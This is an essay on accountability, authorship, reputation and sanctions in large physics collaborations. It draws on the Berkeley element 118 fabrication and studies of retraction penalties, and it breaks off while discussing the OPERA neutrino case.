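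They could have done this well before publication. For the first run, Ninov had shown his colleagues only handwritten notes. A computer log of the same data, from 13 to 15 April 1999, did not contain the chains. The team submitted its paper on 25 May, almost six weeks later.

Even an outsider could have found reason to suspect the paper. Radioactive atoms decay at random, so a set of decay times should be widely spread. In 2000 the physicist K. H. Schmidt tested the published times and found them too close together. A member of the Berkeley team later ran a million simulated experiments, and only 0.82 per cent of them produced times more tightly clustered than the reported ones.

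The committee did not accuse any of the 14 co-authors of taking part in the fabrication, but it found it "incredible that not a single collaborator checked" the chains against the raw data. It concluded that the group had failed in its responsibility to verify an important discovery. The group had also kept poor records. Ninov and another physicist, Kenneth Gregorich, had loosely shared the leadership with the rest of the team, and nobody seemed to have led it properly. In January 2001 a separate review had recommended an independent analysis of all the data, but the group apparently did not start one until June.

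Co-author Albert Ghiorso had been discovering elements for half a century. He explained in Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002) that with such complicated equipment "you tend to trust the group's best guy to do it right". That is understandable, but it meant that readers who saw 15 names had only one person's word that the decay chains existed.

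The need for every author's signature also delayed the paper's formal retraction by about a year. In 2001 the group sent a retraction to *Physical Review Letters*, which had published the paper, but the editors declined to print it because Ninov, who was suspected of inventing the data, would not sign. He told Physics Today that the others had written it behind his back. The journal published the retraction in July 2002, as an editorial note on behalf of all the other authors.

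The APS adopted new guidelines on co-authors' responsibilities in November 2002. By then, a similar scandal had broken at Bell Labs, where the materials scientist Jan Hendrik Schön had falsified data. Under the guidelines that Aihara and colleagues quote, all authors share responsibility for a paper. Some are responsible for the whole paper as an accurate, verifiable report, and others make specific, limited contributions. Every collaboration should have a process for checking its results, in which members can raise criticisms and questions, and all members should know how the process works.

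This standard is realistic. Each author should be able to say who checks the raw data, though they need not all check it themselves. If Ninov's co-authors had asked in May 1999 who had done this, they would have realised that nobody had checked the data.

Most of the speakers at a discussion of physics ethics that the APS reported in 2003 thought relying on others to try to reproduce results had made physicists feel too secure. Such attempts did expose the problem with element 118, but that took two years. They would also be a weak safeguard for a result that only one experiment in the world can produce.

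### Whether anyone can answer for the whole

The Berkeley paper had few enough authors that one of them could have checked all the important steps. Rebecca Kukla, Eric Winsberg and Bryce Huebner argue that in some research nobody could do this, even in principle. They call research radically collaborative when people with different expertise, working in different places, each do a part that the others cannot fully assess. The main example in Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) is medical research spread over many sites, which Kukla considers "in an important sense unauthored".

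Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla developed the argument in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014). It starts from the kind of choice Wilholt describes, in which researchers weigh one sort of error against another. In a drug trial, a doctor at one hospital decides whether a patient's headache counts as a side effect. A statistician elsewhere decides how to handle patients who dropped out. Each choice makes the drug look slightly safer or more dangerous, and depends partly on which mistake the person making it thinks is worse.

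A written protocol can settle only some of these choices in advance, because unexpected cases always come up, and no one can work out from the final figures how each person decided. The doctor and the statistician can each answer for their own part. But no one can answer for the conclusion as a whole, because that would require justifying the overall balance of risks, and no one knows what that balance was.

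Large physics experiments fit this description in some ways. In the search for Higgs decays to muons, the ATLAS analysts multiplied one of their uncertainties by five and wrote that down, so a critic can question it. The people who aligned the muon chambers and measured the luminosity made their own judgements, but the analysts received mostly the resulting numbers and their uncertainties. Probably no one in ATLAS could list all the cautious and less cautious choices behind the final figure.

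If accountability requires being able to justify every choice on demand, then Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla are probably right that nobody is accountable for most large experiments. But the fourth ICMJE condition requires only that an author get questions investigated and resolved. A spokesperson who doesn't understand the luminosity measurement can still do that by sending questions about it to the people who do, and publishing a correction if they find a mistake.

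This weaker kind of accountability works only if the experts are still around and have kept good records. The three philosophers do not think the problem is hopeless either, and propose that collaborations model their own organisation to show who makes which choices, what interests those people have, and how those interests could affect the result. ALICE's internal notes provide part of this information for the analysis, but they are meant for reproducing a result and need not record anybody's interests.

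### The collaboration as author

Another reply is that the author of such a paper is the collaboration itself. In a 2003 essay, the historian of science Peter Galison described how physics collaborations use rules about drafts, review and signing to speak with one voice. In *Governing Epistemology*, he asks how thousands of people come to a conclusion about the Higgs boson or a black hole's shadow, and when they in effect vote on whether a result is valid. He notes that many scientists dislike the idea of such a vote. The philosophers K. Brad Wray and Jeroen de Ridder have also argued for recognising collective authors.

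This view has a lot in its favour. A collaboration keeps the data, has people who can reanalyse them, and continues after members leave or die. It can therefore explain and correct a result better than almost any of its members. CDF did so when it re-examined its puzzling muons. At Berkeley, if the group had formally been the author, its leaders could have retracted the paper in 2001 whatever Ninov thought.

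But the Berkeley group would have needed leaders who were clearly in charge, and it had none. Calling the group the author would not have made anyone open the data files. A collaboration can answer for its results only if particular people have the job of checking them and replying to critics, as ALICE's reviewers and Editorial Board do. Standing collaborations have such a structure much more often than medical trials whose teams break up when the trial ends, so Kukla's argument is stronger for medicine than for particle physics.

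Collective authorship also does not settle who is to blame. To find out who had fabricated the chains, the Berkeley committee had to compare log files and ask who could run the program in 1999. It would have had to do the same if the paper had carried only the group's name.

The CDF case gives a further reason to keep individual names. CDF as a body had reviewed the muon paper and decided to publish it, so naming "the CDF Collaboration" as the author would have been accurate. But because the paper listed individual names, outsiders could see that almost a third of the usual ones were missing and that the members were divided.

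## Reputation and whether fear of losing it keeps researchers honest

Readers learn very little about a physicist from finding their name on an author list, though they could learn something from the names missing from CDF's muon paper. Most of the 32 people from ATLAS and CMS interviewed at CERN in the summer of 2004 considered publication records useless for deciding whom to hire. Twenty of them had a median of about 105 papers, and one had 603. Most said that they were authors of papers they hadn't read. The European Committee for Future Accelerators reported a similar doubt in its summary of the views of large collaborations, noting that being one of 2,000 authors seemed to have more "social/collaborative" than scientific value (ECFA, 2020).

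Physicists still have to decide whom to hire and whose calibration to rely on, so they judge one another by other means.

### How members become known

Word of mouth matters most to a researcher's reputation. A student based at CERN may rarely see the adviser at her home university, so her most influential letters of reference often come from people in her working group, who know whether she is dependable and whether she has solved a problem that others could not. Many of the physicists interviewed thought that even a new solution to a difficulty in building the detector could carry a lot of weight.

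A senior physicist who writes a reference for someone outside her own group needs records to draw on. ATLAS's *Recognition of Individuals* (2020), a reply to a European working group, describes a database of each member's contributions and every post they have held, and an internal note for each publication that lists the analysis team and what each person did. CMS's *Recognition of individuals in large collaborations*, written for the same working group, mentions guidance for people who write references and a public database in which members can describe their own work.

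Outsiders see much less of this. *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations* (Boumediene, Gangler and colleagues, 2022) drew on discussions with 64 collaborations and reported that information about who did what usually stays in members-only areas. Almost all the collaborations were reluctant to publish their analysis notes. CMS feared that competitors would use its ideas and that its mistakes would become public. It also pointed out that many members write no analysis notes because they are busy running the experiment, so outsiders who judged people by their notes would underrate these members.

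A hiring committee in another field therefore has to rely on the word of a physicist inside the collaboration, who may be relying on a database entry. This is another case of epistemic dependence, but here the referee often likes the candidate and wants her to get the job.

Conference talks are more visible. CERN Courier's *Standing out from the crowd* (2019) reports a 2018 survey with 1,347 responses, in which physicists considered talks and convener posts (leading a working group) to be among the most important signs of a scientist's success. Collaborations decide who gives the talks. ATLAS ranks candidates by their contributions, by nominations from project leaders and others, and by how long ago they last spoke. Candidates must have done a minimum amount of technical work in the previous three years, and newcomers get credit towards their rank for finishing their qualification task. CMS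 considers expertise, service and who needs the exposure. A talk on a CV may thus show that colleagues think highly of the speaker, or only that she hadn't spoken recently or needed the exposure.

Convener posts should be better evidence, because a bad convener causes trouble for everyone in the group. Boumediene and colleagues recommend giving these posts to postdocs and keeping senior scientists active in the groups so that they can see how younger members perform. But members don't always know why someone got the job. In ATLAS, a search committee appoints the conveners of the main physics groups after a collaboration-wide call for nominations, but the physics coordinators choose the subgroup conveners. When ATLAS surveyed its members, they were reasonably satisfied with the openness of elections but less satisfied with that of appointments made by individuals. CMS thought it should be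 asked whether appointments favour "the vocal or the well-known".

Members get noticed by doing prominent tasks, but leaders give those tasks to people they have already noticed. A quiet physicist at a small institute that can't afford to send her to CERN may do excellent work for years without becoming known for it. One woman at CERN described leading a technical project that finished on time, while management gave the official responsibility to a man who had come to the laboratory only once, to borrow screwdrivers. In a field with shorter author lists, she could have pointed to her papers as evidence of her work.

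In a survey reported in *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025), 81 per cent of early-career researchers felt heard in their local research group, but only 54 per cent felt heard in their larger collaboration. Researchers whose views go unheard probably find it harder to build a reputation.

Some honest work also leaves little trace. ATLAS gives the example of two teams that develop rival solutions to the same technical problem. The collaboration adopts one, and the other team has nothing to show for its effort. If that team discovered that its own design didn't work and promptly said so, it helped the whole collaboration, but only close colleagues are likely to remember it.

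### Information and stake

Reputation supports trust in two ways. Others can learn about a researcher from her reputation, and she has a reason to be careful and honest, because she would lose her good name if colleagues found that she had not been.

Reputation can be evidence of reliability and an incentive to be honest, but one can exist without the other. A physicist who retires next month has little left to lose, but her thirty years of careful calibration are still good evidence that her last calibration is sound. A new student may have a whole career at stake, even though nobody knows much about him yet. An AI system might have a record but nothing at stake.

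Reputation can inform people who are deciding whom to rely on only if accurate news reaches them. For it to give a researcher a stake in behaving honestly, she must believe that news of misconduct would spread, and she must care about that. If managers give the credit for her work to somebody else, she has less to lose, however honest she is.

The two functions can also work against each other. A well-regarded researcher may have more to lose from cheating but also a better chance of getting away with it, because colleagues check her work less. This seems to have happened at Berkeley, where Ninov's co-authors on the element 118 paper trusted his analysis partly because he was the group's best analyst.

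### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how strong the stake has to be. Suppose a researcher considers inventing a result. Let *G* be what she would gain, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *L* the value today of all the future standing she would then lose. A person who cared only about her own interests would be deterred if

*G* < *p* × *L*

Future standing is worth less than present standing, so the model discounts it. If standing is worth 1 a year and each year counts for 0.95 of the year before, then over *n* years

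*L* = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = (1 − 0.95ⁿ) ÷ 0.05

All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Years left in the field | *L* | Largest gain deterred if *p* = 0.1 | Largest gain deterred if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.7 | 1.57 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.195 | 0.020 |

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a researcher with 30 years left in her career would refuse a gain worth a year and a half of good standing, but one with two years left would accept any gain worth more than about ten weeks of it.

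Delay in discovery makes this worse. The table assumes that colleagues find out at once. If they took five years, the researcher with 30 years ahead would already have enjoyed five of them, and *L* would fall from 15.7 to about 11.2. If they took two years, as with element 118, the researcher with two years left would lose nothing.

Large collaborations depend heavily on people with short horizons. Most doctoral students and many postdocs will leave particle physics, because there are far fewer permanent jobs than candidates. Their colleagues seem aware of the problem. One physicist on a two-year fellowship at CERN complained that he had less responsibility than in his previous experiment because people knew they couldn't rely on someone who was going to leave. He was probably thinking of continuity more than honesty, but the model implies that colleagues shouldn't rely on such a person for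 either.

Researchers who leave the field may still have a reputation to protect. A bank might not want to hire a physicist who invented data, and neither would most other employers. People who are leaving also tend to have less to gain from inventing results. A student who has already accepted a job in software needs a thesis that passes, and a spectacular false result would only attract attention to it. She is more likely to be tempted to skip the last month of tedious checks.

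The postdoc who badly wants to stay is at more risk of cheating. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of a permanent job, and an invented result would raise it to 50 per cent. If someone detects the fraud, which has probability *p*, she loses the job. Cheating gives her a 50 per cent × (1 − *p*) chance of a career, which is better than 20 per cent if *p* is below 60 per cent. The value of the career doesn't affect the comparison, because the career is both what she hopes to gain and what she might lose. Making jobs in physics more attractive would therefore do nothing to keep her honest. More secure jobs would help, since a postdoc whose chance was already 80 per cent would have much less to gain by cheating.

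The chance of detection depends on the kind of work. An analyst who invented a new particle would face rival experiments and hundreds of suspicious colleagues. A faked muon momentum scale would also soon come to light. But a physicist who made up the result of a cross-check that nobody repeats would be fairly safe. The risk grows with repeated cheating. If each instance had a 10 per cent chance of being detected, someone who cheated ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of being found out.

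For science as a whole, the chance of fraud being caught may well be low. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) puts the rate of retractions at roughly one per ten thousand articles. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey in which accounting researchers estimated that 17.1 per cent of other researchers had falsified work. That guess could be far too high, but suppose that only one article in a hundred contained invented data. Even if every retraction were for fraud, which is far from true, journals would be catching only 1 per cent of the fraudulent articles.

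Detection is not clearly catching up either. A 2025 study of the networks behind fraudulent publishing, reported in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, found that organised fraud was outpacing efforts to correct it.

### What researchers lose when a paper is retracted

Several groups of economists and other social scientists have tried to measure the penalty by looking at what happens to authors after a retraction. Most of them look at citations to papers the author had published before the retraction. The content of those papers hasn't changed, so if people cite them less, they have probably changed their opinion of her. Citations to her later papers would be a poor measure, because she might also have lost her grant or her motivation.

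Lu and colleagues studied retractions in all fields using the Web of Science, a large citation database. They traced about 45,000 earlier papers by 1,737 authors who had each had one paper retracted. They matched each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had received similar numbers of citations up to the retraction. After the retraction, the authors' earlier papers received on average 6.9 per cent fewer citations a year than the matched ones. The loss grew from 4.7 per cent in the first two years to 12.5 per cent after five.

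This applies only when somebody else reported the problem. Lu and colleagues found no loss for authors who reported their own errors, which happened in about a fifth of retractions. Colleagues may reward people for owning up, or the errors people report themselves may be more innocent. Either way, a researcher who finds an honest mistake in her own paper has little reason to hide it, which helps a collaboration that needs its members to speak up about a faulty calibration.

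Azoulay and colleagues compared 376 faculty members at American medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published in the same issues of the same journals. They measured citations to earlier papers, leaving out those on the same topic as the retracted one, since researchers might have abandoned the topic without thinking less of the author. Citations to the remaining papers fell by about 10.7 per cent a year relative to the comparison group. The fall was 8.2 per cent after honest mistakes and 17.6 per cent after misconduct.

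They explain these differences with a model of how colleagues learn. Colleagues believe with probability *r* that a researcher is reliable. Unreliable researchers have retractions *k* times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability that this researcher is reliable falls to

*r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *k*)

| Belief before the retraction | After, if *k* = 2 | After, if *k* = 6 | After, if *k* = 25 |
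|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 80% | 67% | 40% | 14% |
| 95% | 90% | 76% | 43% |

Colleagues mostly attribute a star's retraction to bad luck if retractions are only weak evidence, but even a star's reputation suffers badly if the evidence is strong, as with proven fraud. In the table, a researcher at 95 per cent loses 5 points when *k* is 2, fewer than anyone else. When *k* is 25, she loses 52 points, more than the 46 lost by a researcher at 50 per cent but fewer than the 66 lost by one at 80 per cent. With even stronger evidence, the star would lose the most.

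The citation data fit this fairly well. For stars, the most-cited quarter of authors, citations fell by about 7.6 per cent after a mistake and 17.4 per cent after misconduct. Other authors' citations fell by 9 to 10 per cent in either case. The evidence that stars suffer more for misconduct than for mistakes is reasonably solid, but Azoulay and colleagues describe the gap between stars and others as statistically more tenuous.

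Misconduct made up 38 per cent of the stars' retractions and 42 per cent of the others', which is hardly any difference. This result doesn't fit. If stars were more reliable than others, and misconduct were much stronger evidence of unreliability than a mistake, the stars' share should be clearly smaller. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that other scientists may read too much into misconduct by stars, or may hear more about it. They also consider whether scientists shun a disgraced star's work partly to punish and deter, in which case citations would reflect that motive as well as beliefs about the work's reliability.

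### Who bears the loss

When a joint paper is retracted, eminent scientists may get less of the blame than their co-authors. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) compared co-authors on the same retracted paper and found that citations to the earlier work of eminent authors hardly fell, while less eminent authors lost substantially, especially when they had worked with someone eminent. The title refers to the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that famous scientists get most of the credit for joint work.

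This finding and the apparently opposite one from Azoulay and colleagues could both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Jin and colleagues compared people within a team, while Azoulay and colleagues mostly compared professors in different teams and left out students and postdocs. A professor could lose more than other professors do and still lose less than her own student. Azoulay and colleagues add that Jin and colleagues excluded cases in which someone had several papers retracted at once, which readers would find much harder to blame on bad luck.

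This pattern is worrying for people who want reputations to keep researchers honest. The senior author usually decides which results to publish and how hard to check them. If her students take the blame, she has less reason to check. The students have more reason to check, but they may not be able to insist on seeing the data.

In contrast to findings that blame spreads to colleagues, *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports that the penalty for a retraction stays with the authors mainly responsible and doesn't reach their institutions or other coauthors. That is fair to innocent colleagues, but it also means a university or team leader loses little by failing to notice problems.

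Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, followed 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding people with several retractions. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 per cent had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. That percentage excludes the many authors who were still publishing.

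These departures can't all be blamed on the retraction. Many students leave science after publishing a paper or two, whatever happens to their papers. The 16.9 per cent who stopped the year before may already have known of an investigation, or they may just have graduated. But Memon and colleagues also matched 2,743 of the authors with similar people who had no retraction, and those with a retraction still left earlier. Their statistical model implies that an author was five to six times as likely to leave in a given year after a retraction as before one.

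The people who left around the time of the retraction had much shorter careers behind them, and more of them had papers retracted for misconduct or plagiarism than for mistakes. The gap between the retracted authors and their matches was larger when the retraction received more online attention. Yet 64 per cent of the retracted papers never received any, so a researcher who expects that nobody outside her field will hear about a retraction may well be right.

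Among those who stayed, Memon and colleagues compared 2,348 with similar authors over the next five years, and found that the authors with retractions kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive, but the new ones had more citations on average. Even authors whose papers were retracted for misconduct found new collaborators who were more productive than those their matches found. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, studied 24,209 authors with retracted papers and found little change in their networks compared with those of co-authors who had never had a retraction.

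The comparison includes only authors who kept publishing after a retraction, so it may leave out those whose colleagues abandoned them. Some of those who remain may have earned respect by retracting a paper themselves. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one retraction ruins a scientist for good.

The consequences of misconduct can be mixed, as they were for Charles Glueck, whose case Azoulay and colleagues describe. Glueck was a leading cholesterol researcher with 200 publications when the US National Institutes of Health censured him for serious misconduct in 1987. The *New York Times* covered the case, and he had to resign from his university. He never received funding from the institutes again, but he became medical director of a hospital's cholesterol centre and was still doing research in 2014.

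In the model, someone caught cheating loses all her future standing. If she lost only 17.6 per cent of it, which is the average fall in citations after misconduct, *L* would be about 2.8 instead of 15.7 for a person with 30 years ahead. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the largest deterred gain would drop from 1.57 to 0.28. An *L* of 2.8 is too low for someone like Glueck, who also lost his job and funding, but 15.7 is probably too high for most people.

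### Penalties and deterrence

None of these studies shows how many researchers stay honest because they fear such losses. The data cover researchers with retracted papers, and those among them who committed fraud were evidently not deterred. The data leave out people who considered fraud and decided against it, as well as those who got away with it. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, they can't measure the benefits of fraud. Those benefits may be large when fraud goes undetected, since retracted papers tend to attract unusually many citations beforehand.

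Deterrence also depends on what researchers believe before they act. A postdoc who has never heard of Lu and colleagues will judge the risk by rumours and famous scandals. She may believe that one retraction would end her career, and this exaggerated fear would keep her honest better than the truth would. Or she may know a professor who survived a retraction comfortably, and so fear one less.

A better test would look at what happens when the penalty or the chance of detection changes. Suppose a collaboration began to repeat one in ten of its calibrations, chosen at random. Members might become more careful, but the repeats would also uncover bad work that would previously have gone unnoticed, so the number of known cases could rise even while the true number fell. The collaboration would therefore have to compare the results of the random repeats from year to year and ignore problems found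 in other ways.

It is also unclear how far the evidence applies to physics. Azoulay and colleagues studied medical schools, and biomedical journals published about half the retractions in Lu and colleagues' data. In those fields, readers associate a paper with a few people. If one member of CMS fabricated a calibration, other physicists would keep citing the hundreds of earlier papers she had signed with everybody else, so her citation count would barely change. Colleagues would penalize her informally, by no longer recommending her for talks and posts, and she might also face formal penalties.

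Those channels could do more damage to a career than a fall in citations, since a few phone calls can settle who gets a job in a small field. They could also fail completely, because a member whose institute had promised the calibration might remain unknown to the analysts who used it, and her colleagues at the institute might prefer to deal with the matter quietly.

### Self-interest or character

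Philosophers have argued about whether a stake of this kind could be enough. In *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987), Michel Blais argued that self-interest could be. He drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any single round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. In Axelrod's computer tournaments, a simple strategy called tit for tat did best. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

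Suppose two researchers repeatedly exchange results. If both do careful work, each gains 3. If one passes on shoddy work while the other is careful, the careless one gains 5 and the careful one gets nothing. If both are careless, each gains 1. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, cheating once brings an extra 2. In the next round the partner retaliates, and the cheat gets nothing instead of 3 before cooperation resumes. Cheating once therefore leaves the cheat worse off on average if the chance that the partner notices and the two deal with each other again is above two-thirds.

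Blais holds that researchers can rely on one another without assuming that their colleagues are morally good, because cooperation is in everyone's interest over time. This plausibly describes two groups that share a detector for fifteen years. If the team that aligns the muon chambers supplies bad positions, the analysts soon notice and complain, and the team will need something from the analysts next year.

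However, most of the 6,000 members of ATLAS never deal with each other twice, and many never meet. Word about them has to pass from one partner to the next, so the argument relies on the same informal channels that overlook quiet people and hidden work. The two-thirds threshold is also high, and an analyst's chance of noticing a faked cross-check could be far below it. A student in her last month also has no next round in which cheating could count against her.

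Responding to Blais in 1991, Hardwig accepted that better institutions could reduce the need to rely on people's character, but denied that they could remove it, because people have to run the institutions. Someone must repeat the calibration and report honestly that it came out differently, and someone else must investigate without protecting a friend. Fear of being caught could keep those people honest too, but then somebody would have to watch them, and at some point in this chain a person has to do the job properly without being watched.

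Defenders of Blais could reply that members of a collaboration all watch each other, as buyers and sellers do in a market with nobody in charge, so the watchers need not form a chain. This reply is fair when many people can see the work. It's weaker when only one or two colleagues could detect a problem and they have little to gain by reporting it. A member who raises a suspicion risks a friendship and weeks of unpleasant meetings, and if she is right, the collaboration has one fewer result to publish.

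Frost-Arnold objected in 2013 that self-interest keeps a colleague honest only if the person who relies on him has the power to punish him for cheating. A junior scientist who shares an idea with a famous professor usually doesn't. If the professor publishes it as his own, complaining may harm her more than him. Frost-Arnold argues that when juniors reasonably collaborate with such people anyway, they are trusting the senior scientists' moral motives. The project leader who lost the credit to a man who borrowed screwdrivers was in this position, and nothing justified such trust in her case.

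Frost-Arnold also argued that relying on self-interest can backfire. People who notice that their colleagues are using threats to keep them honest may take offence and cooperate less, or do only what the rules require. A supervisor who demanded a signed log of every hour on shift might get complete logs but less attention to the plots. Hardly anyone has tested this in physics collaborations. Members there accept a lot of checking without seeming to resent it, perhaps because everyone's work goes through the same review.

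The moral account's weak point is that character is hard to see. Members mostly infer it from past conduct, and an ambitious person who was honest only out of prudence would have the same record as a conscientious one. The two would behave differently only when the chance of detection fell or the prize grew, and by then a colleague may already have relied on the wrong one. Hardwig and Frost-Arnold are probably right that collaborations need people of good character for work that nobody will check, but they give less help with finding them.

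Collaborations can at least reduce the amount of such work. If two people calibrate the same chambers independently, or if the analysts can trace a correction to the person who made it, the chance of detection rises for everyone, including the student with two years left. At *p* = 0.5, the risk of detection would deter her from seeking dishonest gains of up to nearly 1, or half the standing she has left to lose. Someone would still have to pay for the second calibration, and the person who did it would get even less credit than whoever did the first.

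## Sanctions, suspension and expulsion

Colleagues can punish a member informally by no longer recommending her for talks and posts, and she may never find out why. Collaborations also have formal penalties. ALICE, for example, suspends the signature rights of students who finish their service late. Some collaborations put many more steps between a warning and expulsion than others.

### From a quiet word to a vote

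One of the clearest lists of penalties comes from Virgo, which runs a gravitational-wave detector near Pisa and publishes many of its results with LIGO. The Virgo Collaboration (2022) can give a member a formal warning, ban them for a time from speaking on its behalf, suspend their signature right, or exclude them. If a whole group is at fault, it can also suspend the team leader's vote. A steering committee made up mostly of team leaders decides on these penalties, by simple majority for anything short of exclusion. Only the spokesperson can propose excluding an individual.

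In 2024, the GlueX Collaboration at Jefferson Lab in Virginia adopted a more gradual procedure for offensive behaviour. One of its diversity and inclusion officers first tells the person that someone has complained, without investigating or assuming fault. If the complaints continue, the Collaboration Board sends a written warning that lists what it will do next. It can then bar the person from shifts, meetings, conference talks or mailing lists, usually for between two months and a year, or remove them from leadership posts. If the behaviour puts a colleague in danger, the officers report it straight away to the board and the laboratory's ethics officer.

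The 2015 CMS constitution has no such list. When an individual seriously violates the rules, the spokesperson tells the team leader, who should take "appropriate action". If that doesn't settle the matter quickly, it goes to the Collaboration Board, which decides what to do. The *CMS Code of Conduct* (2019) gives this procedure as the most serious response to harassment and bullying, so it was still in force four years later.

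LIGO treats groups that don't do their work differently from people who break the rules. Under the October 2024 bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, a group's membership expires if its annual agreement goes unsigned because of non-performance for two cycles in a row. Everyone in the group immediately loses their signature right. This happens without a vote, and the group can apply to rejoin.

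LIGO can also expel a person or a group for wilful or egregious violations, including violations of its code of conduct. Expulsion requires two thirds of the votes cast by the Council, LIGO's governing body, and ends the right to sign later papers. In 2023, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC Policies and Procedures* contained a draft expulsion procedure. The spokesperson or the chair of the conduct committee could recommend expulsion, or the question could arise from an issue brought to the Council. The accused could submit a written statement before the Council discussed the case and voted. The collaboration has since updated its expulsion rule in version 24 of the bylaws and issued new policies in September 2026, so some of these steps may have changed.

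Collaborations usually require a two-thirds majority to remove an institute or group, but their turnout requirements differ. The last column below is for a vote with the lowest permitted turnout and no abstentions.

| Collaboration | Who votes | Minimum turnout | Smallest share of all voters who could remove a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Institutes on the Collaboration Board | One third | 22% |
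| GlueX | All members | More than half | Just over 33% |
| Virgo | Steering committee | Two thirds | 44% |

CMS counts blank ballot papers as votes cast, which makes motions harder to pass, although its quorum for amending its constitution seems surprisingly lenient at half of the voting members. If 90 institutes voted on an expulsion, with 55 in favour, 25 against and 10 blank, the motion would fail in CMS with 61 per cent. It would pass in LIGO and Virgo with 69 per cent, because they ignore abstentions.

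The group also gets some warning. GlueX gives a team leader at least sixty days to respond before its members vote, and CMS must announce the meeting well in advance and hold a full discussion.

### What a collaboration can take away

A collaboration can't dismiss a physicist who invents data, as his university can, because it doesn't employ him. Virgo is not a legal entity and manages no money of its own. The CMS Collaboration relies on agreements signed by CERN and the funding agencies to make institutes comply with its constitution. It also leaves each person's participation up to their institute, which is presumably why a complaint goes to the team leader first.

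Employers' rules often take priority too. If the *Code of Conduct* of OzGrav, an Australian centre for gravitational-wave research, conflicts with the code of a member's university, the university's code applies. Under their *Code of Conduct for the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the Virgo Collaboration* (2026), the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations refer conflicts they can't resolve to the accused person's institution, and may then act on its findings.

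The first version of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC policy for formal complaints* excluded disputes between members of the same institution, so a student with a grievance against her supervisor had to take it to the university that employed him.

A collaboration controls its data. LIGO gives members free and equal access to data from its detectors as long as they follow its rules. People who leave can't use anything confidential they learned there, and groups that leave must hand over their code and unfinished results.

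LIGO also controls much of what its members say in public. It treats an invitation to speak about its science at a conference as an invitation to the collaboration, and members need approval to accept. This rule doesn't cover university seminars, so a physicist whom LIGO had barred from conferences could still give those.

Members can also lose the chance to hold leadership posts. Virgo looks for leaders with a "flawless track record of abiding by the Collaboration rules", so a formal warning may harm an ambitious member more than missing a few talks would.

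How much these penalties hurt depends on the person. A student halfway through a thesis on unpublished data could lose years of work if the collaboration cut off her access to the data. A professor with several hundred papers would hardly notice a year without new ones on his CV, though he might mind his colleagues knowing the reason.

Expulsion is also a lighter penalty for someone who is about to leave anyway. People who leave LIGO on good terms normally stay on the author list for another 12 to 18 months. An expelled member loses that authorship, but members lose access to confidential data whichever way they leave.

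### Graduated sanctions and the commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without exhausting them. One feature they had in common was graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass on the common out of season might demand some sake. Villagers who kept breaking the rules could lose access to the common, and in the worst cases the village could banish them.

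Small first penalties make sense when people break rules by mistake or because they are in difficulty. A heavy fine would make them resentful and perhaps less willing to cooperate later. A light one reminds them of the rule and shows everyone else that somebody is keeping watch, so those who obey the rule don't feel foolish.

Virgo and GlueX come closest to this pattern. LIGO gives an underperforming group two cycles to improve, but its bylaws list no steps before expulsion for someone who breaks the rules. CMS lets its board choose any response, which is flexible but leaves members unsure what to expect. Mild penalties are also easier to use, since a team leader who would hesitate to expel a colleague may be willing to vote for a warning.

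Service work is the part of a collaboration that most resembles a commons. If someone misses a shift, people notice within minutes, and GlueX reports the absence to its Collaboration Board. Ostrom's villagers could similarly see which of their neighbours was taking too much water.

Fabricated data are harder to detect, so small penalties no longer deter offenders. Suppose, as in the earlier model of reputation, that a year of good standing is worth 1. If colleagues notice an offence 90 per cent of the time, a penalty of 0.1, or about five weeks of good standing, deters gains of up to 0.09. If they notice only 1 per cent of the time, the penalty must equal nine years of good standing to deter the same gains. Fabrication, such as inventing a calibration, is also deliberate, so the case for leniency towards a first offender is much weaker.

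Oddly, GlueX has detailed steps for dealing with offensive language but refers scientific misconduct to its Physics Analysis Coordinator without listing any penalties. Its members may have dealt with offensive language more often. They may also expect the employer to deal with fraud, since only the employer can dismiss anyone.

### Cases that became public

Collaborations make hardly any of their sanctions public. LIGO's original complaints procedure required closed meetings, with no recordings and no lawyers, friends or colleagues present. In GlueX only the current officers can see the log of complaints, and they give the board summaries without identifying details. This confidentiality protects people who complain and people who are wrongly accused. It also means members rarely learn what happens to someone who breaks the rules, and outsiders can't tell whether collaborations impose sanctions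 every year or almost never.

In the best-known cases in physics, no collaboration formally expelled a member. In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have over the same 730 kilometres. Some members left their names off the paper because they wanted more checks. A few months later OPERA found faults in its timing system, including a badly connected optical fibre, and the effect disappeared.

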